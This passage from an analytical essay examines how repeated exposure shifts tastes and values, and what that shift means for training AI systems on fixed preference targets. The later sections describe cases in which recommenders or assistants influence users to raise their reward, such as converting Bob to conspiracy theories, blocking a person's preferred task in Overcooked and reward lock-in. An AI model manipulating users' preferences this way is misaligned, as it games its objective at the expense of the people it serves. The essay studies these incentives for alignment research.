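The salt trials suggest that old exposures do lose their influence, but over months rather than an afternoon. A 30-year-old has eaten roughly 30,000 meals, and three months add fewer than 300, or about 1 percent. If every meal counted equally, three months on a low-sodium diet would barely have changed people's taste, yet they came to prefer about half as much salt.

Habituation is another reason to expect slower change. Under the exposure rule, liking for a repeated item rises toward a maximum and never falls, but Montoya and colleagues found that liking for pictures eventually declines. The model's return to baseline doesn't capture this decline, because it works the same way whether a person sees one picture a hundred times or a hundred different pictures. The model therefore probably overstates how much people would come to like an image feed that kept the same look.

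The model also makes liking spread too easily. Its items share features, so a child who learns to like daikon should automatically like broccoli more, because the two share many aroma compounds. Karagiannaki and colleagues found no systematic effect of this kind. *Effectiveness of a kindergarten-based intervention to increase vegetable intake* cites some evidence that acceptance spreads within a food category. But in its own trial, one-year-olds offered several vegetables at least six times each showed only a weak and inconclusive rise in total vegetable intake.

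Repetition may have no effect on preferences for some things, which an average γ does not show. *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* describes a study in which repeated servings did not lead children to eat more raw broccoli, but adding a familiar sauce did.

Competing exposures reduce *s*. If a service supplies half of a person's listening, the radio, shops and friends supply the rest, and a fifth of the service's tracks are AI-made, *s* is 0.1. The Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010) describes a similar problem with bread. Gradual cuts to its salt go unnoticed only if all bakers make them, because otherwise people compare loaves and prefer the saltier one.

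People can also avoid what they don't like. Suppose 20 of every 100 tracks are AI-made and a listener immediately skips half of those. The listener then hears 10 AI-made tracks out of 90, and *s* falls from 0.2 to 0.11. But people don't always restore what they had when they're free to do so. The Institute of Medicine describes a 13-week study in which cooks roughly halved the sodium in participants' food and let them use a salt shaker as much as they liked. The participants replaced less than 20 percent of the missing sodium, probably in large part because salt sprinkled on the surface tastes stronger than salt cooked into the food.

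Besides lowering people's first rating, an AI label might slow preference change further by weakening the effect of each exposure. In the product-design experiment, emphasising a product's unfamiliarity cut the gain per exposure by 85 percent. If an AI label had the same effect, γ would fall from 0.14 to about 0.02, and 90 percent of the change would take roughly 100 exposures. This is a guess by analogy, since emphasising unfamiliarity is different from naming AI as the maker.

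### Extending the chatbot trial

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in ratings between friendlier and cooler chatbots narrowed by 0.36 points per session and was 4 points at the twentieth session. If it kept narrowing at that pace, it would vanish after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks of weekday conversations.

That calculation is only an illustration, because a straight-line trend can't continue for long. After a year of weekday conversations, the trend would put the cooler chatbots more than 80 points ahead on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues modelled the change as a straight line, so their estimates don't show whether it was already slowing in the fourth week.

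The gap might instead shrink by the same proportion each session, as it would under the mere exposure rule. Going from 11 points to 4 in 19 steps means shrinking by about 5 percent per session. At that rate, the gap would be about 2 points after 11 more sessions and 1 point after 26 more. It could also level off at 3 points if some people go on preferring a friendly manner. All three possibilities fit the same starting and final figures.

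A gap in ratings can also reverse. Emotional conversations were initially rated 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. On the fitted line, it was gone by about the thirteenth session, and political conversations were 1.6 points ahead by the twentieth. Fitting a straight line may have created part of this reversal, since the line would continue past zero even if the real ratings had only converged.

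The trial's fixed weekday schedule also differs from ordinary use, in which a bored user can take a week off. If the boredom is habituation, the chatbot may regain some of its appeal during the break.

A measured rate carries over best to people who start out about as unfamiliar with the thing as the participants were and encounter it in a similar way and about as often. It also helps if researchers kept measuring until the change levelled off. Researchers did this in the year-long salt trial, so its endpoint is much more trustworthy than any endpoint for chatbots. But the Institute of Medicine notes that nobody knows how long the new preference lasts once people leave the diet, or whether lowering the salt in a single product, such as bread, would change people's taste for that product. The trials cut sodium by more than a fifth, and *The Influence of Taste Liking* leaves open whether smaller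 cuts would change what people like.

### What could speed change up

Personalisation could help a service keep people's attention long enough for a new taste to form. If it raised every listener's exposures by 28.9 percent, as Spotify's personalised shelf did for podcast streams overall, people would reach a given number of exposures in about 22 percent less time, a modest gain. In the chatbot trial, participants noticed when the personalised chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 against 33.0 for the version without memory, but they did not find it significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful.

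Greater volume can fit the same number of exposures into less time. Children who got daikon twice a week were eating 56 g of it by the fourth snack, less than two weeks after the first. Those who got it every two weeks reached their peak of 68 g at the seventh snack, about 12 weeks after the first. Six months after the series, the two groups' intakes did not differ significantly, so the faster schedule seems to have saved time with little loss in later intake. But a feed can show a hundred pictures in an hour, far outside the range of these trials, and boredom may cancel much of the gain. If preference depends on relative exposure, extra volume alone would have no effect.

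Adjusting content to people's responses could have a larger effect, because it can change where taste ends up as well as how fast it moves. Suppose a service always sets the share of AI-made items equal to the user's current taste for them. Taste then stays the same on average across users, but each item shifts an individual user's taste slightly, the service adjusts the next selection to match, and nothing brings the taste back. Under the exposure rule, every user eventually ends up with only one kind of item. A user whose taste starts at 0.1 has a 10 percent chance of ending with only AI-made items and a 90 percent chance of ending with none.

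The speed of this drift depends heavily on γ. If *p* is a user's taste, then *p*(1 − *p*) measures how mixed it is, and each item multiplies the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across users by 1 − γ². This average halves in about 34 items when γ is 0.14 and in about 7,000 when γ is 0.01. A service can prevent the complete loss of variety by choosing some items of both kinds regardless of the user's responses.

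Curmei and colleagues simulated a more active strategy, in which the system offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. Compared with the standard method, users' tastes moved through the catalogue faster, and the system achieved higher ratings and more variety. When users' tastes were fixed, the strategy did worse than the standard method. The simulation used two features and γ = 0.1, so it shows that such a strategy could work in principle but does not estimate its effect on real people.

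A system could also change what it offers in steps too small for people to notice. According to the Institute of Medicine, people generally can't detect a change of less than about 10 percent in a taste's concentration, although some foods become noticeably worse after smaller cuts. Cutting the salt in soup by 10 percent at a time would take eight steps to get from 0.72 percent to below 0.33 percent. At one step a month, this would take eight months, compared with the three months on a low-sodium diet. But people who switch to such a diet strongly dislike the food at first, and if a feed changed as abruptly, its users would probably leave at that stage. Small steps may therefore be faster in practice when people are free to leave.

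### Estimates by type of preference

The ranges below are rough estimates of how long most of the change would take for a typical regular user. Individuals will vary a great deal.

| Type of preference | Estimated time | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| A particular song, picture or dish that is new and not disliked | 5 to 20 exposures, spread over days or weeks | Up to about 1 point on a seven-point scale |
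| An unfamiliar style or genre | 1 to 6 months of varied examples | Smaller than for a single item, and may fade |
| The level of something that feels normal, such as saltiness or a chatbot's friendliness | 1 to 4 months, if most of what the person meets changes | Possibly large, while the new supply continues |
| Willingness to use AI for a particular purpose, such as confiding | 1 to 3 months | 5 to 12 more people in every 100 |
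| A favourite genre of many years | Years | Small |
| A broad appetite, such as for sweetness or novelty | More than 6 months, if it changes at all | Close to zero |

The first and third estimates have the most evidence behind them, although the evidence for the third is mainly about salt. The last depends almost entirely on the sweetness trial by Čad and colleagues, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial for novelty. The estimate for an unfamiliar style matters most for AI-made music and pictures, but it is among the weakest. It relies heavily on the electronic music study, which found a slight rise in openness that may not have lasted.

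## Whether a changed taste is a changed preference

A person who once found opera boring and chose the cinema instead may later buy season tickets to the opera. If a preference is a disposition to choose some things over others, this person's preference has changed. But some economists would say that the person wants the same things as before and has become better at getting them from opera. The difference matters for alignment because aligning an AI system to a fixed target is easier to defend if people's deepest preferences are fixed.

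### Opera as a skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They take on an apparent counterexample from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. On their account, people don't want tickets or recordings as such. They want "music appreciation", which they produce for themselves out of listening time and "consumption capital", meaning the experience and training that help them enjoy music. In symbols,

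*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*), with *M* = *f*(*t*, *S*),

where *U* is the person's satisfaction, *M* is music appreciation, *Z* is everything else they want, *t* is listening time and *S* is their music capital. Past listening and education add to *S*, so each hour yields more appreciation, while the function *U* never changes.

Stigler and Becker describe this as a fall in the price of appreciation, measured here in time. A newcomer who gets one unit of appreciation from a three-hour opera spends three hours on that unit. An experienced listener who gets three units from the same opera spends only one hour on each, and so consumes more for the same reason that people buy more strawberries when the price falls.

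Capital can also shrink. In Stigler and Becker's example of heroin, past use lowers the euphoria a person gets from each dose. A user who is reluctant to give up euphoria as it becomes more expensive will take more heroin and still feel less euphoria, though their tastes have stayed the same. Stigler and Becker call this a harmful addiction, but only because past use reduces capital. They argue that someone who accurately foresaw the consequences and still chose heroin would be worse off if others stopped them from using it.

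### Preferences that move

Economists of habit formation put the change in the preferences themselves. Robert Pollak, whose work on the subject began around 1970, used a linear model in which the amount of a good that people feel they need rises with how much of it they consumed before. von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives a rule that, for a single good, reads

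d*z*/d*t* = *α*(*x* − *z*),

where *x* is how much a person consumes now, *z* is the level of consumption their preferences have adapted to, and *α* is the speed of adaptation. Suppose someone used to no opera starts hearing two hours a week, and *α* is 0.1 per week. After about seven weeks, their preferences are those of a person used to one hour. Curmei and colleagues' rule for mere exposure is the same idea in separate steps.

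Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, lists mere exposure among the ways people acquire preferences, and compares the process to picking up an accent. He counts a disposition as a preference only if it explains what people do outside the setting that produced it. An employee who attends the opera only when the company pays is responding to an incentive, but if the same employee moves to a town without an opera house and plays recordings at home, they have acquired a preference for opera. Bowles also writes that likes which begin with exposure become permanent reasons for behaviour. This claim is too strong, because many children in the feeding trials lost their new tastes within months.

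### What could tell them apart

Ticket sales alone can't show whether a changed taste is a changed preference. Suppose a woman rates an evening at the opera 2 out of 10 in January and 6 in December, and rates the cinema 5 both times. She may get three times as much appreciation from opera as before and value appreciation exactly as she always did, or she may get the same appreciation as before and value it three times as much. In both cases, she switches from the cinema to the opera.

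Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. An article in *Mises Daily* objects that they have defined changes of taste out of existence by relabelling each one as a change in capital. The objection is fair unless someone can measure the capital separately from the choices it is supposed to explain.

An experiment with opera could test whether a changed taste is a changed preference or, as Stigler and Becker argue, a gain in skill. An experimenter might play operas to newcomers for several months and regularly test whether they can recognise a returning melody or tell two singers apart. If liking rose only in those who improved on these tests, that would support Stigler and Becker. If it rose just as much in people who had learned nothing, a change of preference would be the better explanation. Earlier experiments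 suggest that liking can rise without much skill. It rose for pictures that people saw too briefly to notice, and for music regardless of complexity, although skill should help most with complex pieces. One could count ease of processing as a very basic skill. But if Stigler and Becker's "capital" includes everything that repetition does to a person, their theory no longer predicts much.

Salt and sugar allow another test, because researchers can ask people how strong a food tastes as well as how much they like it. If people on a low-salt diet still want the same sensation of saltiness but now get it from less salt, their underlying preference hasn't changed. The low-sugar diet doesn't fit this account. People found food sweeter afterwards but still liked the same amount of sugar best, so they had apparently come to prefer a stronger sensation of sweetness. A defender of fixed tastes could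 reply that people want something else from pudding, such as comfort, but would then need a way to measure it.

Some changes need neither theory. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes fundamental preferences from those that people derive from them using information. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will want the left one after learning that it is the winner, but their desire to win hasn't changed. Recommendations on MovieLens probably worked mostly in this way, since they told users which films would suit them. *Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, mentions a related theory called learning by consuming, in which people find out what they like by trying it. If this is what happens, some newcomers to opera should learn that they love it and others that they can't stand it. Mere exposure should instead raise liking on average,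 as it did for Zajonc's nonsense words, which gave people little to discover.

Other predictions of Stigler and Becker's theory don't distinguish it from some habit models. The theory implies that older people adapt less to a new environment, because their capital suits the old one and they have fewer years left to benefit from acquiring more. A habit model in which old experiences fade slowly has the same implication. Their theory also implies that fewer people would take up opera if they knew the local opera house was about to close, since they would benefit less from learning to enjoy it. A habit model in which people foresee how their tastes will change implies this too.

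On present evidence, skill probably explains much of how people learn to enjoy opera, while the effects of brief, unnoticed repetition look more like changes in preference. Even if Stigler and Becker were entirely right, their fixed preferences would be hard to use as a target for an AI system, because they are for things like appreciation and prestige, which ordinary feedback doesn't measure directly. Clicks and ratings concern particular recordings, and a recording's value to a listener depends on the listener's current capital. A model trained once on a newcomer's ratings would keep predicting boredom at the opera after the newcomer had learned to love it.

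### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Whether satisfying an acquired want does a person any good is a separate question, which economists argued about long before recommender systems existed. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, attacks the idea that producing ever more goods must be worthwhile because people want them. If production also creates the wants, through advertising or envy of the neighbours, it "only fills a void that it has itself created". He imagines a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Finding him the shirts would be admirable, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith calls this reliance of wants on the process that satisfies them the dependence effect. He concludes that people may be no better off at a higher level of production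 than at a lower one.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepts that most wants are learned but denies that this makes them unimportant. He thinks only the wants for food, shelter and sex are probably innate, and that people learn the rest from seeing what others enjoy. If learned wants were unimportant, he argues, all of art would be unimportant too. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed, and he did not acquire his own taste for Jane Austen independently. Schools also try to give children a taste for literature, sometimes with help from writers.

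Nobody longed for opera before composers invented it, so Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its worth. But Galbraith's objection would still apply to an opera house that filled its seats through a large advertising campaign and then cited the full seats as proof that the city needed it. It applies equally to a music service that gives its listeners a taste for trance and then cites their trance streams as evidence of how well it serves them.

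To tell whether the new want was a gain, one would have to compare the listener's life with what it would have been without the want. Someone whose morning coffee mostly relieves caffeine withdrawal is close to Galbraith's man with the demons, since the drink removes a discomfort that earlier drinks created. An opera lover who gets hours of pleasure and doesn't suffer much when the season ends fits Hayek's argument better. The cases differ in how much enjoyment the want brings beyond relief, and counting tickets or streams doesn't measure that.

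In a concession that matters for AI, Hayek writes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thinks this is impossible because every producer competes with others, and because the example of other consumers influences people more than any single producer's pressure. Bowles offers some support, citing studies in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands.

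A chatbot is harder to classify, because a company supplies it but the user talks to it much as they would to a friend. A recommender system, unlike a poster, can also adjust to each listener. Still, the effects researchers have measured fall far short of determining anyone's wants. Hayek's safeguard should weaken as one service supplies a larger share of what a person hears, especially if their friends get their music from it too.

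Stigler and Becker reject Galbraith's premise as well. In their view, advertising works by persuading people, correctly or not, that a product gives them more of what they already want. If posters convince a man that a night at the opera brings twice as much prestige as he had thought, the price of prestige halves for him and he buys a ticket. He may have been wrong to believe the posters, but his tastes haven't changed, so people whose preferences are fixed in this sense can still be manipulated.

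### Telling good changes from bad

Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish changes of preference that people should welcome from those they should distrust. Most of these proposals concern larger events than hearing a song 15 times.

The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), examined people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls the resulting preferences adaptive preferences, a phrase von Weizsäcker uses more broadly for any tendency to favour one's present situation. In Elster's sense, they form through a process that the person doesn't notice or control, unlike a deliberate effort to change one's character. They also tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available again, whereas preferences that come from learning tend to last. If a man who can't afford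 the opera calls it pretentious, then warms to it once he gets free tickets, his earlier dislike was probably an adaptive preference.

Mere exposure doesn't fit this pattern. A listener whose feed is full of trance can still play anything else, so no option is out of reach. People often don't notice exposure changing their taste, which would count against the new taste, but a fondness for the songs of one's childhood also often forms unnoticed. Reversibility is a poor test too. People who go back to salty food lose their taste for less salt, but that hardly shows that the healthier taste was self-deception.

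Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. In one of her examples, Bill has never cared for classical music, but he takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night and subscribes to the symphony. None of this serves anything he already values. According to Thomason's review of the book, Callard argues that Bill can still be rational because he acts on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an idea of the good that he knows to be incomplete. He expects to understand the value of music better once he has learned to appreciate it.

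Bill's new taste is his own work because he pursued it for what he took to be a reason, unlike the taste of someone who comes to like opera because it kept playing in a café. This difference affects who deserves credit for the new taste, but not whether the taste is good or bad. Most people's love of their native landscape or their grandmother's cooking wouldn't count as aspiration either. The two processes can also combine, since a person may start with the café's playlist, become curious and then enrol in Bill's class.

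L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as whether to have a child. People can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and it may change what they care about most, so they can't simply consult their present preferences. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. A person can ask this before deciding to emigrate or train as a singer. There is no such moment of choice when taste changes over many short tracks, because no single track transforms the listener, and the change has already happened by the time it is large enough to notice.

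The remaining option is to ask the person, but the answer depends on when one asks. Before a taste changes, people often have no view, as with a style of music they have never heard, and they would refuse many tastes they are later glad to have, such as a taste for chilli. Afterwards they usually approve, because the new liking also affects their judgment. Telling them how they acquired the taste would make that judgment better informed but not independent, since they would still have the liking.

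von Weizsäcker compares this difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. His solution is to look at paths instead of choosing between two selves. Suppose a person can get from one way of life to another through a series of steps, each of which they prefer at the time, and no such series leads back. The destination then counts as an improvement. This works only if the steps can't form a circle, and they can. Someone used to jazz might prefer opera, someone used to opera might prefer folk, and someone used to folk might prefer jazz. von Weizsäcker proves that circles are impossible if getting used to a thing never lowers its standing against what the person had before, and if some further conditions hold, including that people always prefer more of everything. Pollak, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, had earlier found a counterexample to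 a related conjecture of his, that a single unchanging utility function lies behind people's long-run choices.

Repetition can violate the condition about getting used to things. A listener who tires of one song prefers another, then tires of that one and returns to the first, and each switch is an improvement at the time. Treating the choice as one between months of listening, instead of between single songs, would remove some of these circles. A more serious problem is that approval of each step may not justify the result. von Weizsäcker assumes that people would accept a path of improvements even if they knew it would change their preferences. That is plausible for rising incomes but less plausible for Alice, who might also have approved of every step as her assistant soothed away her worries about fast food.

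None of these criteria separates good tastes from bad ones when both come from mere exposure. Elster and Callard both focus on how a preference arises, and exposure produces welcome and unwelcome tastes in the same way. Judging a taste has to rest on something else, such as its effect on the person's health, friendships or range of interests.

### Tastes and moral values

An opera lover who loses interest in opera doesn't have to justify the change, but most people would think that someone who stopped caring about honesty had become a worse person. A value, unlike a taste, includes the belief that its object deserves the attachment, and people expect to be able to give reasons for it. Exposure can make a thing more agreeable without producing that belief. Someone who has come to love opera need not think the city should fund it ahead of a hospital.

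Bowles counts both tastes and values as preferences, and cites an experiment that suggests values can change quickly too. In 1965 Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people perform different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The researchers reported changes in the participants' attitudes, from beliefs about how to organise a work group to abstract values concerning the individual and society, although nobody had mentioned those subjects. Bowles interprets this as people extending behaviour that succeeded in one area to the rest of life. If so, they learned from success, which mere exposure does not provide. The changes may also have been a passing mood, since they appeared within four hours.

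Other evidence suggests stability. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values, and treat values as relatively persistent. They cite research suggesting that early-life conditions shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If so, a trial of a few weeks with adults would find little change in values even if growing up with AI had a large effect.

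Whether someone's musical taste changes is poor evidence of whether their moral values do. Experiments with chatbots are more relevant to values than experiments with songs, because conversation gives people reasons, approval and the impression of another mind. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendlier model left people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. This is a belief rather than a taste or a value, but it may lead people to think they owe AI systems something.

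## What changing preferences do to methods that assume a fixed target

A developer who trains an AI system on someone's preferences has to take those preferences from some moment. The choice of moment matters only if the preferences change. In that case, the system could serve the preferences the person had when they signed up, the ones they have today, or the ones its own output will have helped to form, and these may conflict.

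### A model in which the standard can move

Carroll and colleagues designed the DR-MDP to make this choice explicit. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice with four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The DR-MDP adds the cognitive states a person can be in and gives each one its own reward function. In symbols, it is

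(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*),

where *S* is the set of world states, Θ the set of cognitive states and *A* the set of actions. *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′. *R* contains a reward function for each θ.

In the ordinary model, an action changes the world and the person judges the result by a constant standard, whereas in a DR-MDP the action can also change the standard. The person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects their ratings, such as beliefs and moods, because a developer who has only ratings can't easily separate these from preferences. So a listener who is bored with a song for one afternoon may count as having a new θ, even if their underlying preference is the same.

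Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by every standard the person could come to hold. The developer then has to decide which standard to use. The table gives four common choices for a plan of *n* steps, where *r*(*a*ₜ, θ) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to the action at step *t*.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Whose judgment counts | Closest current practice |
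|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ) | The person at each moment | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning on clicks |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₙ) | The person at the end | RLHF, if each word is a step |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θ₀) | The person at the start | A reward model learned once, then used to plan long interactions |
| Myopic reward | *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ), one step at a time | The person now, ignoring later steps | Most other recommenders; RLHF, if each answer is a step |

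RLHF appears twice because it can fit either description. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, when any flattery may already have worked, so the rating reflects the rater's final state. But training usually optimizes only the next answer, which makes it myopic over a whole conversation.

These matches are loose. They depend, among other things, on the system being able to infer a person's cognitive state from its data and on everyone's preferences changing in the same way. Otherwise, the learned reward function blends the preferences of many people at many moments. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that most developers fit a single reward model to pooled data, so this blending is probably the usual case.

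### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a theory at −100. Seeing one theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state.

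Over three steps, the two simplest plans score as follows.

| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Myopic reward (first step) | 10 | −100 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob loses 100 points at first but produces a net gain from the third step. Under final reward, converting him is the better choice even in a one-step plan, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. The system does not convert him under initial or myopic reward.

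Carroll and colleagues argue that a higher total rating doesn't necessarily show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because adding up his ratings assumes a point means the same to him before and after the change. In another of their examples, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the change, and inaction 25 and influence 20 after it. The person prefers inaction in both states, but real-time reward favours influence because the changed person rates everything higher. Repeated exposure might have a similar effect, since it can make people more favourable even to unrelated things. A service would then get higher ratings without suiting its users any better.

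The ratings alone can't determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use the same ratings for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, as for Bob. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until she has started and then welcomes. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the system that converts Bob, but any rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

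### Reward lock-in

Initial reward seems the safest choice so far, but it protects Bob only if the developer recorded his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If the developer recorded them afterwards, the plan with the highest reward is to keep showing him theories and, if he happens to lose interest, to convert him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues use the term reward lock-in for cases where the system keeps a person in a particular state, or keeps acting on an old standard, when the person might otherwise have changed.

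Their example closest to mere exposure is based on the cooking video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person enjoys adding onions, carrying plates or a mix of the two. Each time they do one of these tasks, their taste moves halfway towards it. This is the exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues with γ = 0.5.

Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get more enjoyment from it than someone who loves plates. If the person starts out loving plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward can gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and acquires a taste for onions. A robot that maximises initial reward can gain by keeping the person away from the onions, even when adding one would help the team, because the person might come to love them.

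Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that maximises reward under his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to hate it, because it doesn't count his new preferences.

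### When changing a taste pays

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a condition under which real-time reward always favours changing someone. It applies when:

- the person has only two possible reward functions, an original and a changed one;
- the world has finitely many states and nothing happens by chance;
- the system can cause the change with a particular action, and the change is permanent.

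Suppose the system can get a higher average rating per step after the change than it ever could without the change. Then, if it plans far enough ahead, every optimal plan includes the change. The rating lost in making the change is limited, while the gain grows with each further step and eventually exceeds the loss.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover tastes that fade when exposure stops. But the same reasoning applies if the system can keep up the exposure, as a music service can.

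An invented example shows how this could work with mere exposure. A listener always rates style A 6 out of 10. They rate style B 4 at first, and each exposure to B adds 0.2 until the rating reaches 7. The *n*th B track therefore gets a rating of 4 + 0.2(*n* − 1) up to the 16th track, and every later one gets 7. The table compares the total ratings from playing only A with those from playing only B.

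| Tracks played | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 66 | 55 |
| 16 | 96 | 88 |
| 24 | 144 | 144 |
| 25 | 150 | 151 |
| 100 | 600 | 676 |

By the 11th track, the listener likes B as much as A, but the service is still 11 points behind where it would be if it had played only A. It breaks even after 24 tracks and is ahead from the 25th. Mixing the styles never beats the better of playing only A or only B, because each B track makes the next one more rewarding. A system that maximises real-time reward over 25 tracks or more will therefore play only B, which is worthwhile because the listener's taste changes.

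A myopic system compares 6 with 4 and plays A. It makes the same comparison before every track, so it never plays B and the listener never comes to like it. Initial reward also favours A, however long the plan, because it scores every B track at 4. Final reward favours B for shorter plans than real-time reward does. After 11 exposures the listener rates B 6.2, and final reward applies that rating to all 11 tracks, including those the listener disliked at the time.

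How soon B's total rating overtakes A's depends heavily on the assumptions. If each exposure added only 0.02 points, B would not move ahead until the 227th track. If B started at 5.5 and levelled off at 6.5, it would be ahead from the 7th. If its rating never rose above 6, it would never move ahead. The three-point rise in the main example is larger than most exposure experiments give reason to expect, and boredom could bring B's rating down again. Changing a taste is therefore most likely to raise the total when the listener already likes the two styles almost equally.

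Making a system myopic doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead is rewarded for showing it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer horizons.

A system can also be less myopic than it looks. In 2016 YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the user's whole viewing session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that a system converges on the choices a long-range planner would make if the company always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result and keeps retraining its predictions on what happens. This requires accurate predictions, which are hard to get in practice. In the example with two styles, the company would also need data from listeners who had heard a long run of B.

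### Stale targets and moved targets

A fixed target can go wrong in three ways, which call for different evidence.

- **A stale target.** The listener's friends get them into style B, but the system still relies on a record that says they rate it 4.
- **A target moved by accident.** The listener rates B 6.5 from the beginning, so even a myopic system plays it, and the rating then rises to 7. The system changed the listener's taste but would have played B anyway.
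- **A target moved because moving it scores well.** The listener rates B 4, and the system plays it because the rating will rise.

To tell whether a system changes a listener's taste by accident or to raise its score, one can ask what it would do if that taste were fixed. It would still play B in the first case but switch to A in the second. One can't distinguish the cases from a log of plays and ratings, because both produce many plays of B and a rising rating. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence incentives to cover both, since accidental influence can also do harm.

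### Evidence of stale targets

The most direct evidence comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues in *Moral Change or Noise?* (November 2025). They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a patient would gain and how many children depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The main analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

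On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did this least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. These percentages combine changes within and between sessions, so they could partly reflect lapses of attention.

Better evidence of real change comes from Keswani and colleagues, who trained a neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 least consistent people, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. If these people's answers had only contained a constant amount of noise, the errors should have stayed level. The increase suggests that their standards were drifting, or that they were getting more careless as the study went on.

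Inconsistency also made people harder to predict. When each person had their own model, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 most consistent participants. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse for all groups.

The study lasted days and used laypeople and invented cases, so it doesn't establish lasting changes in preference. But it shows that a record of someone's judgments can become less accurate within two weeks without any AI influence. A record can also become outdated because tastes change, as they did in the salt trials and in the month of conversations with friendly chatbots.

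Drift can also harm trained models. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes theory and experiments on direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The standard form of the method performed worse when preferences drifted.

### Evidence of accidental change

The month-long chatbot trials fit this description. Friendlier chatbots increased interest in AI companionship, even though the researchers had tuned them for their manner and not for their effect on what users wanted. The changes in these trials may have been temporary.

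The introduction to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists further experiments. In one, writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the AI in these experiments was designed to take a side, so the results are stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds than that it does so by accident.

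Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published their own contribution in July 2026: a mathematical model of what happens when everyone has a personal assistant and social norms keep changing. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and closes a fraction λ of the gap between the record and the user at every step. Talking to the assistant pulls the user a fraction α of the way back towards the record. Experience pulls the user a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a single user ends up trailing them by

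(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the lag is *v*/*w*. In the paper's standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated its record five times as fast, it would add only 20 percent to the lag. In this model, the total error always rises with α, so any constant pull towards the past increases the error while conditions are changing.

Users in the model rely on an assistant more when its record matches their values. Users and the assistant can therefore agree closely while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In simulations with 1,000 users, users took longer to recover from a sudden change in norms when the pull was stronger, and faster updating removed much of the delay.

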